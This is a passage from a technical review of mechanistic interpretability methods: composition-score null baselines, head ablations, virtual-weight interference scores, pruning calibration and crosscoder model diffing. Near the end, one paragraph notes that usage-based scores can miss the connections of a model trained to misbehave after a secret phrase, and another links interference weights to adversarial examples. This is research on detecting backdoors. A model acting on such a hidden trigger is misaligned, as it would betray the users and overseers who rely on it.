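This affects one of Wang's conclusions. The share of head pairs with a selected connection rises from 6.4 percent in adjacent layers to 13.9 percent ten layers apart, which Wang takes as evidence of long-range communication. Suppose the median score is 0.045 with a spread of 0.010 in adjacent layers, and 0.035 with a spread of 0.004 ten layers apart. A score of 0.048 would be above the median by 0.3 times the spread for adjacent layers and 3.25 times the spread for distant ones. The distant pair would probably be selected and the adjacent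 pair would not, even though their scores are equal. The rise could come from a narrower spread at long distances, and comparing the raw scores of the selected pairs would help to test this.

### What happened when Wang disabled a group of heads

Wang linked the heads of GPT-2 small wherever the method had selected a connection, then used a clustering algorithm to divide them into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, which copy repeated sequences. To test this community, Wang gave the model the same 128 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Wang disabled heads by replacing what each one carried from other positions with its average.

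| Disabled heads | Number | Copying advantage lost | Lost with random heads from the same layers, median (highest of five sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% (1.4%) |
| L4H11, which attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% (36.1%) |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% (3.5%) |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% (4.9%) |

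Much of the 94.7 percent loss comes from disabling the five induction heads, which were already known, so the 72.9 percent loss without disabling any of them is better evidence that the map found something new. Disabling L4H11 and the other 24 heads together did far more damage than disabling them separately, so they seem to compensate for each other. But disabling the 24 heads alone did less damage than disabling one of the random sets, so the experiment doesn't show that every member of the community belongs there.

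Results in other models varied. In GPT-2 medium, disabling the matching community removed 93.4 percent of the advantage, while disabling random heads removed 2.0 percent. In GPT-Neo, disabling random heads from the same layers removed 97.1 percent, so the test was uninformative. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which left too few others for a clean comparison within each layer. Disabling that community removed 97.1 percent of the advantage, while disabling random heads from outside it, chosen without regard to layer, removed 2.9 percent.

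The experiment also doesn't test the cutoff. Wang didn't disable communities built with the rotation null or from the highest raw scores for comparison, so we don't know whether the fitted null selected better connections than a simpler rule would have.

### Ignoring strength

Yamagiwa and colleagues measure subspace overlap with the projection kernel, which ignores the singular values and sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces. If the subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the sum equals the number of shared dimensions. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream would have an overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3 dimensions.

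Suppose an earlier head writes with strength 10 along one direction and strength 1 along another. Two later heads each read two directions equally strongly.

| The later head reads | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| the strong direction and an unrelated one | 1 | 0.70 |
| the weak direction and an unrelated one | 1 | 0.07 |

The composition score is better for estimating how much of the earlier head's output gets through to the later head. The projection kernel can reveal a connection along a direction that is weak in the weights, which could still matter if the model's activations along that direction are large. But the kernel can't distinguish that connection from an equally large overlap that carries almost no signal.

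Yamagiwa and colleagues tested several measures on heads with known roles in completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". They ranked all head pairs by each measure and scored the ranking on how well its high-ranking pairs identified these heads. A perfect ranking scores 1. In GPT-2 small, where 36 of the 144 heads had a known role, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

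| Model | Composition score from QK and OV products | Composition score from single matrices | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.395 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.141 | 0.224 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.251 |

The projection kernel did best in all three models, partly because it ignores strength and partly because it uses fewer matrices. It compares one head's output with another's queries using just the output and query matrices, while the usual composition score also includes the value and key matrices. The score in the middle column leaves those out but keeps the singular values. Dropping those two matrices accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in BLOOM and just under a third in GPT-2 small. Unlike the projection kernel, though, the middle score depends on the arbitrary choice of basis inside each head, because changing that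 basis alters the singular values but not the subspace.

The known heads also come from a single task. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may identify connections that matter for other tasks.

They also object that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads changes the composition score. But normalization rules out most such insertions, and they would change their projection kernel too.

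Their random-subspace baseline has the same limitation as the rotation null. Even the pairing type closest to random had a noticeably different spread from the baseline, so they advise caution in using the baseline for significance tests and suggest building one from the observed weights.

### Splitting heads into parts

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked instead at single directions within a head. They started with pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had shown, by running the model, to interact. The composition scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

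They then used singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For the connection from L8H6 to L9H9, one part scored 5 standard deviations above the average of all 64. L8H6 is an inhibition head, which steers L9H9 away from copying the wrong name in sentences like the one about John and Mary.

A whole-head score can hide such a part because its square is the average of the parts' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. Suppose 64 parts have equal weights, one scores 0.30 and the others are at the chance scale of 0.036. The whole head then scores 0.052, the same as if every part scored 0.052. A score of 0.30 for one part would stand out clearly, but 0.052 for the whole head might not stand out among trained pairs.

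Merullo and colleagues checked these parts by editing the weights. Removing the highest-scoring part of an inhibition head usually reduced L9H9's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, though it made little difference for one of the four heads. When they kept only the part of each inhibition head with the highest composition score, the preference was about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the full model. When they kept only the part with the largest singular value, it was 0.04. The directions these heads write most strongly therefore did not carry this signal, which is a good reason not to rely on strength alone.

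Splitting heads doesn't always help. Merullo and colleagues found that no part of the connection from L4H11 to the keys of an induction head stood out. Yet L4H11 is the top-ranked writer into the keys of every induction head on Wang's map, and its connections to induction heads also score among the highest under the projection kernel. The connection may be spread over many directions, so that it shows up in whole-head scores but not in any one part.

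Splitting heads also greatly increases the number of comparisons. Splitting both heads of every candidate connection in GPT-2 small would produce about 117 million scores, and two or three of them would exceed 0.2 by chance alone. Merullo and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by starting from pairs already known to interact.

### A baseline that changes with the coordinates

Another way to build a null is to shuffle the data. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with activations. The paper studies parallel analysis, a statistical method for deciding how many principal components of a dataset are larger than chance would produce. For activations, the dataset is a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the stream.

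1. Compute the variance along each principal component.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its values but loses its relationship to the others.
3. Recompute the variances, repeat the shuffling many times, and set each component's threshold at the 95th percentile.
4. Starting with the largest component, keep components until one fails to exceed its threshold.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the data have a variance of 9 along one principal component and 1 along the other.

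| | Variance of each coordinate | Variance of each component | Threshold for the largest component | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates along the components | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | at least 9 | 0 |
| Coordinates rotated by 45 degrees | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 | slightly above 5, with many tokens | 1 |

The diagonal of the covariance matrix contains the variance of each coordinate. Shuffling removes the covariances between coordinates, on average, but leaves the diagonal unchanged. Rotation preserves the variances of the principal components but changes the diagonal, and the thresholds change with it.

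Karasan tested whether rotations that leave a model's outputs the same change the number of components kept. In a control experiment on four models and 1,200 passages from three question-answering datasets, Karasan centered the activations without standardizing them and used the same random shuffles before and after rotation. The components' variances stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the number of components kept changed for 1,141 passages.

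The changes were frequent but probably small. In the main experiment, which also standardized each coordinate, the typical count was about 39 and the typical change was 2. The method was used there to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and rotation still reversed a median of 26 percent of these judgments. Repeating the analysis with new shuffles and no rotation changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the judgments.

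Standardizing the coordinates makes all the diagonal entries equal, so it removes the cause shown in the example. But standardization depends on the coordinates, and the components' variances after standardizing can differ from one rotation to another.

Karasan also proves that no shuffling method can avoid the problem completely. If a null uses only the data, keeps each coordinate's exact set of values and rotates along with the data, it must also keep all the covariances it was supposed to remove. Random data from a normal distribution with the same total variance in every direction would give a null that doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it would no longer match each coordinate's values.

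The same mistake is possible with weights. Suppose two vectors in GPT-2 small's stream each have a single nonzero coordinate, and a researcher builds a null by shuffling the entries of one. The shuffled cosine is zero 767 times out of 768, so the 95th percentile is zero and any overlap would count as significant. After a typical rotation of the stream, both vectors have nonzero entries in every coordinate, and the 95th percentile rises to about 0.07, even though the actual cosine between the vectors hasn't changed. The rotation null and the fitted null avoid this problem because they depend only on singular values and on scores that stay the same when the stream rotates.

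## Should a connection be weighted by how often the model uses it?

Two features can have a virtual weight far above chance and still never interact, because no text activates both. A null distribution built from the weights can't reveal this. Several researchers have therefore multiplied virtual weights by a measure of how much the model uses them. This often makes a list of connections easier to understand, but the list then depends on the text they used for the measurement.

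### Why useless connections appear

A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a model has to copy three features from one layer to the next through a stream with two dimensions. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the later features read with the same vectors, these are the virtual weights:

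| | Later feature 1 | Later feature 2 | Later feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Earlier feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Earlier feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The computation requires only the weights of 1. The other six weights exist because three perpendicular directions don't fit in a plane. When one feature is active alone, these six weights don't affect the output, because a ReLU turns the negative inputs into zeros. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the later copy of each receives 0.5 instead of 1. But if features 1 and 2 never occur together, the −0.5 between them doesn't increase the loss, so lowering the loss doesn't require shrinking it.

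In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that this problem would remain even if researchers found exactly the right features. Because the features are in superposition, the weights between them must be too.

However, crowding can cause useful interference as well as noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a small autoencoder can arrange them so that the interference strengthens the correct output.

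### Multiplying weights by activity

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in 2024 because they wanted connections that didn't depend on the input. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature activates a later feature. This doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. A virtual weight is the same for every input, so it is a better starting point for general claims.

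Raw weights did well in a study of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The study took the features in a late MLP that varied most across 100 such prompts, then found the first-layer features whose weights connected most strongly to them through one attention head. The top tokens for those first-layer features included two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the vocabulary's 50,257 tokens are two-digit numbers.

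Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had less luck with raw weights at Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later MLP output, on an 18-layer model. One feature promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. They tried two scores that multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of the features' activations:

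ERA = V · E[aᵢ · 1(aⱼ > 0)]

TWERA = V · E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is an average over all tokens in a sample of text. 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 where the later feature is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA, or expected residual attribution, is the earlier feature's average direct contribution over all tokens, with the contribution set to zero where the later feature is inactive. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active, because weak activations often have mixed meanings.

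For example, suppose a later feature is active on 10 tokens in a sample of 1,000. Its activation is 9 on five of them and 1 on the other five, so its average over all 1,000 tokens is 0.05.

| Earlier feature | Activation | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never active with the later feature | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 on the five strong tokens | 0.5 | 0.010 | 1.80 |
| C | 4 on the five weak tokens | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.32 |

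Raw weight gives the top rank to A, which never contributes to the later feature when it is active. ERA ranks C first, and TWERA ranks B first.

Rescaling the earlier feature doesn't change ERA or TWERA, because both multiply that feature's virtual weight by its activation. ERA averages over all tokens, so it tends to be lower for later features that are rarely active. TWERA corrects for this by dividing by the later feature's average activation.

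Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable. The new list kept sensible connections from the old one, such as an Ultimate frisbee feature, and dropped many unrelated ones. But interpretability is a lenient test for this kind of score, because features that are active on the same text tend to be about the same subject, whether or not one drives the other.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a related problem. Many connections with tiny virtual weights got high TWERA scores. In the example, a feature with a virtual weight of 0.05 would rank above A, B and C on both scores if its activation were 40 on all ten tokens. The ranking would then depend more on the activations than on the weights.

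They also warn that TWERA handles inhibition badly. If an earlier feature always switches a later one off, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero. Researchers are therefore more likely to miss strong inhibition than weak inhibition.

Another approach is to use text only to choose which features to study. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts and read the raw virtual weights between them. Most of those connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This approach leaves the weights unscaled, but it only works when a researcher already has a domain in mind.

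### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which connections in a real model are useful, so Olah and colleagues built small networks where they did. In one, the network had to learn connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs through only 16 dimensions. The inputs and outputs formed eight blocks, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block were useful. Some useless connections in the trained network were larger than some useful ones, so no cutoff on size could separate them.

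Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal, uncrowded network would have. The other measures how removing that weight alone changes the loss. Both take a lot of computation in large models, so they tested raw weight size, ERA, TWERA and how often two features are active together as easier-to-compute substitutes for the effect on the loss. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the loss benefit they recovered than by how many useful weights they found. They describe the work as very preliminary.

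### Expanding a small model into 331 million weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization layers, so each virtual weight is an exact product of the model's and transcoder's matrices, with no normalization parameters to fold into the weights and no scale that varies with the input.

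The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights when its MLP was replaced with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and every connection was written out separately.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Token or position to logit, through attention | 84 million |
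| Token or position to feature | 21 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, for attention scores | 105 million |

Training has little freedom to set each connection in the expansion separately. The embedding and unembedding contain only 2.1 million numbers, which determine the direct token-to-logit weights for all 16.8 million token pairs. To shrink one unwanted weight, training has to change a token's embedding or unembedding vector, which also changes thousands of other weights.

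They scored each weight's *effectiveness*, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness*, meaning whether it makes them better or worse. The formula for effectiveness is:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of changes the weight makes to the logits at one position, and Var_p is the variance of that list when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. Raising every logit equally gives a variance of zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities would change without the weight. It is in nats, the same unit as the loss, so weights of different types can be compared on one scale.

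For a weight w that affects a single token's logit, the formula reduces to:

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source (1 when an input token is present, 0 otherwise) and p is the predicted probability of the token it promotes. Suppose an input token makes up one in a thousand tokens of text. It has a weight of 3 to a token whose probability is always 0.00001 in those places, and a weight of 1 to a token whose probability is always 0.1. The larger weight has an effectiveness of 0.000000045 and the smaller one has 0.000045, a thousand times as much.

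Rescaling a feature doesn't change its effectiveness scores either. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues also fixed the problem with inhibition by recomputing the feature's activation without the weight. Suppose a weight contributes −3 and keeps a feature off that would otherwise have an activation of 2. The weight's effect is then −2, whereas a calculation limited to active features would give zero.

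Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when a researcher removes a weight. It is positive for weights that improve the predictions and negative for those that make them worse. For a weight into one logit:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + s · w · 1(the promoted token comes next)]

If w is positive and the promoted token never comes next, the last term is always zero and the logarithm is never positive. The weight then raises the loss at least slightly every time its source is present.

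### "IN", "utions" and "E"

To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and put "E" second, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often. The other top tokens were also upper-case continuations, which fits the all-capitals text where "IN" tends to appear.

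This is strong evidence of interference, because tokens and logits need no learned features, so a transcoder finding the wrong units can't explain the result. It also matches the earlier account of why interference exists, since "utions" is rarely a plausible continuation there according to the model, and keeping the weight therefore does very little harm to its predictions.

Raw weights give little indication of how much effectiveness varies between connections. For the direct weights from "IN", the median size was about a third of the largest, so many weights look fairly important, but the median effectiveness was only a ten-thousandth of the largest.

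### When raw weights work and effectiveness doesn't

Another feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest raw weights connect to an East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, while its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list, so large virtual weights are sometimes the ones a researcher wants.

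Sorting weights by effectiveness can also leave harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones. For example, one feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest raw weights promote Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, but other harmful weights stayed among the helpful ones. Effectiveness depends on the square of a weight's effect, so it doesn't show whether that effect helps or harms.

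Weights into features can be misleading for a different reason. Large inputs can cancel each other. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text, but it also receives position information through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Their sum never exceeded about 30 percent of what the feature needs to activate. The direct weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature activates at certain distances from the start of the text.

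The most effective direct weights gave a better explanation. Attention to code such as "public" excites the feature on both line breaks and other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it from activating on those tokens. A list of the largest positive weights would have missed this inhibition.

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the effectiveness ranking to see how common these patterns are. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, the middle of the ranking mixed helpful and harmful weights, and the weights at the very top were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

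The model had trained on only 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A fully trained model might have fewer harmful weights, so the proportions may differ even if the pattern is the same.

### A better score or a better basis?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss, in nats |
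|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 70 percent of the weights raised the loss very little, compared with the gap between the intact model's loss of 3.38 and the 8.32 that guessing uniformly among all tokens would give. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level. But after removing 85 percent, about 50 million weights still remained. At 99 percent, the expanded model had about as many weights as the original had parameters, and it performed much worse.

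They wondered whether helpfulness could be used to make the model sparser. Measuring it for every weight would take too much compute, so they took a random sample of 7,765. About 48 percent had a positive average effect. That alone is weak evidence that the model needs half its weights, because a weight that does almost nothing is about as likely to come out slightly positive as slightly negative. Most of the total benefit came from far fewer weights. The most helpful 2.4 percent accounted for 90 percent of it, and the most helpful 13.6 percent for 99 percent.

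Even 2.4 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that a sharper score would help little, since pruning by effectiveness already leaves a density similar to what helpfulness suggests. They think a better basis would help more. For example, suppose the model has learned that any of 1,000 word endings can precede any of 1,000 word beginnings. Representing this takes a million weights in a basis of tokens, but a basis that groups the tokens needs only one weight between the groups and 2,000 to record which tokens belong to them.

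Each sampled weight represents about 43,000 in the full model, though, so the harmful ones would together raise the loss by roughly 0.5 nats if their effects simply added. They probably don't, because weights can compensate for one another, and a few large values can dominate a sample like this. Still, removing weights that a score identified as harmful might improve the model while shrinking it, which pruning by effectiveness can't do.

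*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in its version of the 128-input toy model. Its method learns the scores for all the weights together instead of calculating each one from a formula. At each training step, the method picks a random number of weights to keep, partly switches off the lowest-scoring ones, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The learned scores did far better than raw weight, ERA, TWERA or the frequency of joint activation. Pruning with them brought the loss below that of the intact network.

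So there is room for better scores in the toy model. That doesn't settle the question for language models, because the toy model's task is sparse by design and a language model's may not be. Arora and colleagues also didn't test effectiveness on the toy model.

A third option is to train the model differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. Their circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which such circuits were small and readable but could misrepresent the model's computation. Training a new model also doesn't directly explain an existing one.

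### Testing one token at a time

WeightLens, by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, describes transcoder features. It takes candidate tokens from the weights, then runs each one through the model by itself to see whether it activates the feature. The candidates include outlying tokens from the feature's own de-embedding and the tokens that describe any earlier feature with an outlying virtual weight to the feature being described.

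Each test input in this check is a single token, so no sample of text can bias it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticize TWERA for depending on the dataset.

One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it include "Penh" and "Gaulle", neither of which activates it. A layer 18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL" has a very strong virtual weight to the layer 20 feature. This virtual weight was informative even though the direct token list was useless.

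Testing each token by itself can also reject real connections. A feature in layer 3 activates on Python code for drawing plots, and an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. WeightLens dropped those words because they didn't activate the layer 3 feature by themselves. It kept "receptor", which does activate the feature but is unrelated to plotting.

WeightLens often produces no description for features that need context. It found confirmed tokens for 59 percent of features in GPT-2 small, 33 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Its descriptions were usually at least as clear as ones based on the text that activates a feature most, but they were more likely to leave out some of what activates it. The check applies only to input tokens, and WeightLens has no equivalent test for the tokens a feature promotes.

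### What a sample of text leaves out

Scores based on usage depend on the sample, just as a standardized coefficient depends on the spread of its predictor. Researchers who prune models have measured how large this effect can be, though for neurons and ordinary weights, not virtual weights.

*GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by an importance score based on their activations. Rankings from two samples of the same collection of text had a median correlation of 0.98. The median fell to 0.62 when one ranking came from Wikipedia articles and the other from the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Some neurons' ranks hardly changed between the two collections, while others changed a lot. Repeating a measurement on more of the same text can therefore make a ranking look much more stable than it is.

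Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, show what such a ranking can hide. They removed 60 percent of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B with a method that uses sample text to decide which weights to drop and how to adjust the rest. The table gives the share of the original model's performance that remained.

| Text used to choose the weights | General tasks | Code | Mathematics |
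|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mix of four kinds of text | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| None (removes the smallest weights) | 14.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

With web pages as the sample, the model kept most of its general ability but lost nearly all its ability to write code. Ignoring usage was much worse overall, which agrees with the results from Turner and colleagues' small model. With the mixed sample, the model kept almost as much general ability as it did with web pages, and far more of its coding ability. Using a varied sample is therefore an easy improvement, but it can only protect the abilities that someone thought to include.

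Averaging also hides rare connections even when they appear in the sample. Suppose one connection changes the predictions by 1 nat on one token in a million, and another changes them by 0.00001 nats on half of all tokens. Their averages are 0.000001 and 0.000005 nats, so the second ranks higher, although its effect on any one token is negligible. Dividing each score by how often its source is active reverses the order, because the result is the average effect when the source is active. This division doesn't change the order within a single token's list, such as the one for "IN", because all the weights there have the same source.

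A usage score cannot measure how much a connection matters on inputs missing from the sample. If someone has trained a model to misbehave after a secret phrase, and the sample doesn't contain that phrase, the score can be zero for the connections that produce the misbehavior, even though their raw virtual weights are unchanged. According to Wang, a map made from weights covers every channel the weights permit, while a graph of one prompt covers only the channels that prompt uses.

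Even true interference weights might matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A weight may be harmless on ordinary text because the two features it connects are never active together, but it could have a large effect if an attacker activates both. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than useful ones, but they aren't fully convinced that researchers can ignore them.

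The choice of score therefore depends on the question. Effectiveness is a better guide than raw weight for explaining what a model does on a known body of text, and researchers who list connections by effectiveness should say which text they used. A researcher looking for what a model might do on inputs nobody has collected has to start from the raw weights and accept that many of the largest will be interference.

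## Does a feature's decoder length show that fine-tuning created it?

Researchers want to know what changes when developers fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some requests. One way to find out is to train a crosscoder on both models at once and compare the lengths of its decoder vectors.

### One activation, two decoder vectors

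Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For a base model and its chat version, it works like this:

1. Run both models on the same text and take the residual stream vector from the same layer of each.
2. Compute one activation per feature from the two vectors together, using a separate encoder vector for each model.
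3. Rebuild the base model's vector from the features' base decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Rebuild the chat model's vector from the chat decoder vectors and the same activations.

Because the two models share the activations, a difference in how strongly they represent a concept has to appear in the decoder vectors. If only the chat model represents the concept, a base decoder vector would just add error, so training should shrink it toward zero. The usual measure is:

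relative norm difference = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger length)

The measure is 0 when only the base decoder has any length, 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and 1 when only the chat decoder has any length. A feature with a chat length of 1.0 and a base length of 0.1 gets ½ × (1 + 0.9/1.0) = 0.95. Rescaling the feature's activation changes both lengths by the same factor, so the measure stays the same.

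Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative decoder lengths fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features specific to each model and the rest shared. They interpreted the model-specific features as ones learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but described the results as very preliminary and said most of these features were hard to interpret.

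Some later papers instead divide the chat length by the sum of the two lengths. Both formulas put features in the same order, but the same cutoff is stricter under the second. A chat length of 1.0 and a base length of 0.15 give 0.93 with the first formula and 0.87 with the second, so a cutoff of 0.9 counts the feature as new to the chat model only under the first.

### A penalty on length

Lindsey and colleagues trained the crosscoder to minimize the squared error of both rebuilt vectors plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. For each feature, this L1 penalty is:

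λ × activation × (chat length + base length)

where λ sets the penalty's strength. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that adding the two lengths encourages features that belong to only one model. Treating the two decoder vectors as one long vector, with a length of √(chat² + base²), does not. If the chat length is 1, a base length of 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so the sum makes a weak base decoder 20 times as expensive.

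Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this penalty can make an old concept look new. They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose the chat model represents a concept with strength 1 and the base model represents it in the same direction with strength 0.3. If the feature's activation is 1 wherever the concept appears, training minimizes:

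(1 − chat length)² + (0.3 − base length)² + λ × (chat length + base length)

The solution subtracts λ/2 from each strength, stopping at zero.

| λ | Chat length | Base length | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two models are the same in every row. As the penalty increases, the feature passes a cutoff of 0.9 and then loses its base decoder entirely, even though the base model still represents the concept.

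The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two features for one concept. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 20 others, and only in the base model on another 20. Two sets of features can rebuild this perfectly:

| Features | Penalty, divided by λ | Times a feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 160 + 20 + 20 = 200 | 120 |
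| One chat-only, one base-only | 100 + 100 = 200 | 200 |

The two sets have the same penalty, and the second leaves a feature free for something else. But the second set's chat-only feature stands for a concept that the base model also represents on 80 of the feature's 100 tokens.

Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a crosscoder they trained with this penalty. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Decoupling may also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared. They reproduced this pattern in artificial data by varying how often a concept appeared in both models at once. Each decoupled concept adds one exclusive feature to each model's count, which would push the counts toward equality.

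### Looking for the feature in the base model

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer. With the L1 penalty, they found 3,176 features with a relative norm difference of at least 0.9, which they called chat-only.

They tested these features with latent scaling, which measures how much of a feature's chat decoder vector d is present in the base model's activity. It finds the number β that minimizes

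Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − hᵢ‖²

where fᵢ is the feature's activation on token i and hᵢ is the base model's stream vector there. The solution is a regression slope:

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · hᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

Doing the same with the chat model's vectors gives a second β. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. The length of d and the scale of the activations cancel in this ratio.

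Suppose d has length one and the feature has an activation of 1 on ten tokens. The chat model's vectors have a dot product of 1 with d on all ten tokens, while the base model's have a dot product of 0.5 on six and 0 on four. Then β is 1 for the chat model and 0.3 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.3. A base model with a dot product of 0.3 on all ten tokens would give the same ratio, so we can't tell from the ratio whether a concept is always weak or sometimes absent in the base model.

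To tell the two problems apart, Minder and colleagues replaced hᵢ with different parts of the base model's activity. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the part that the other features fail to rebuild, which raises an "error ratio". In latent decoupling, other features rebuild the concept, which raises a "reconstruction ratio".

Of the 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 (67 percent) had a ratio above 0.6 and were therefore false by this test. The number that passed depends on the cutoff. The table counts features with both ratios below the cutoff and includes a second crosscoder, trained with the BatchTopK method.

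| Cutoff for both ratios | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Sorting the L1 features by relative norm difference didn't help find the real ones. For example, one feature that activates when users ask for information the model doesn't have ranked only 2,598th by relative norm difference. It ranked 36th by error ratio and 91st by reconstruction ratio, both sorted from lowest to highest.

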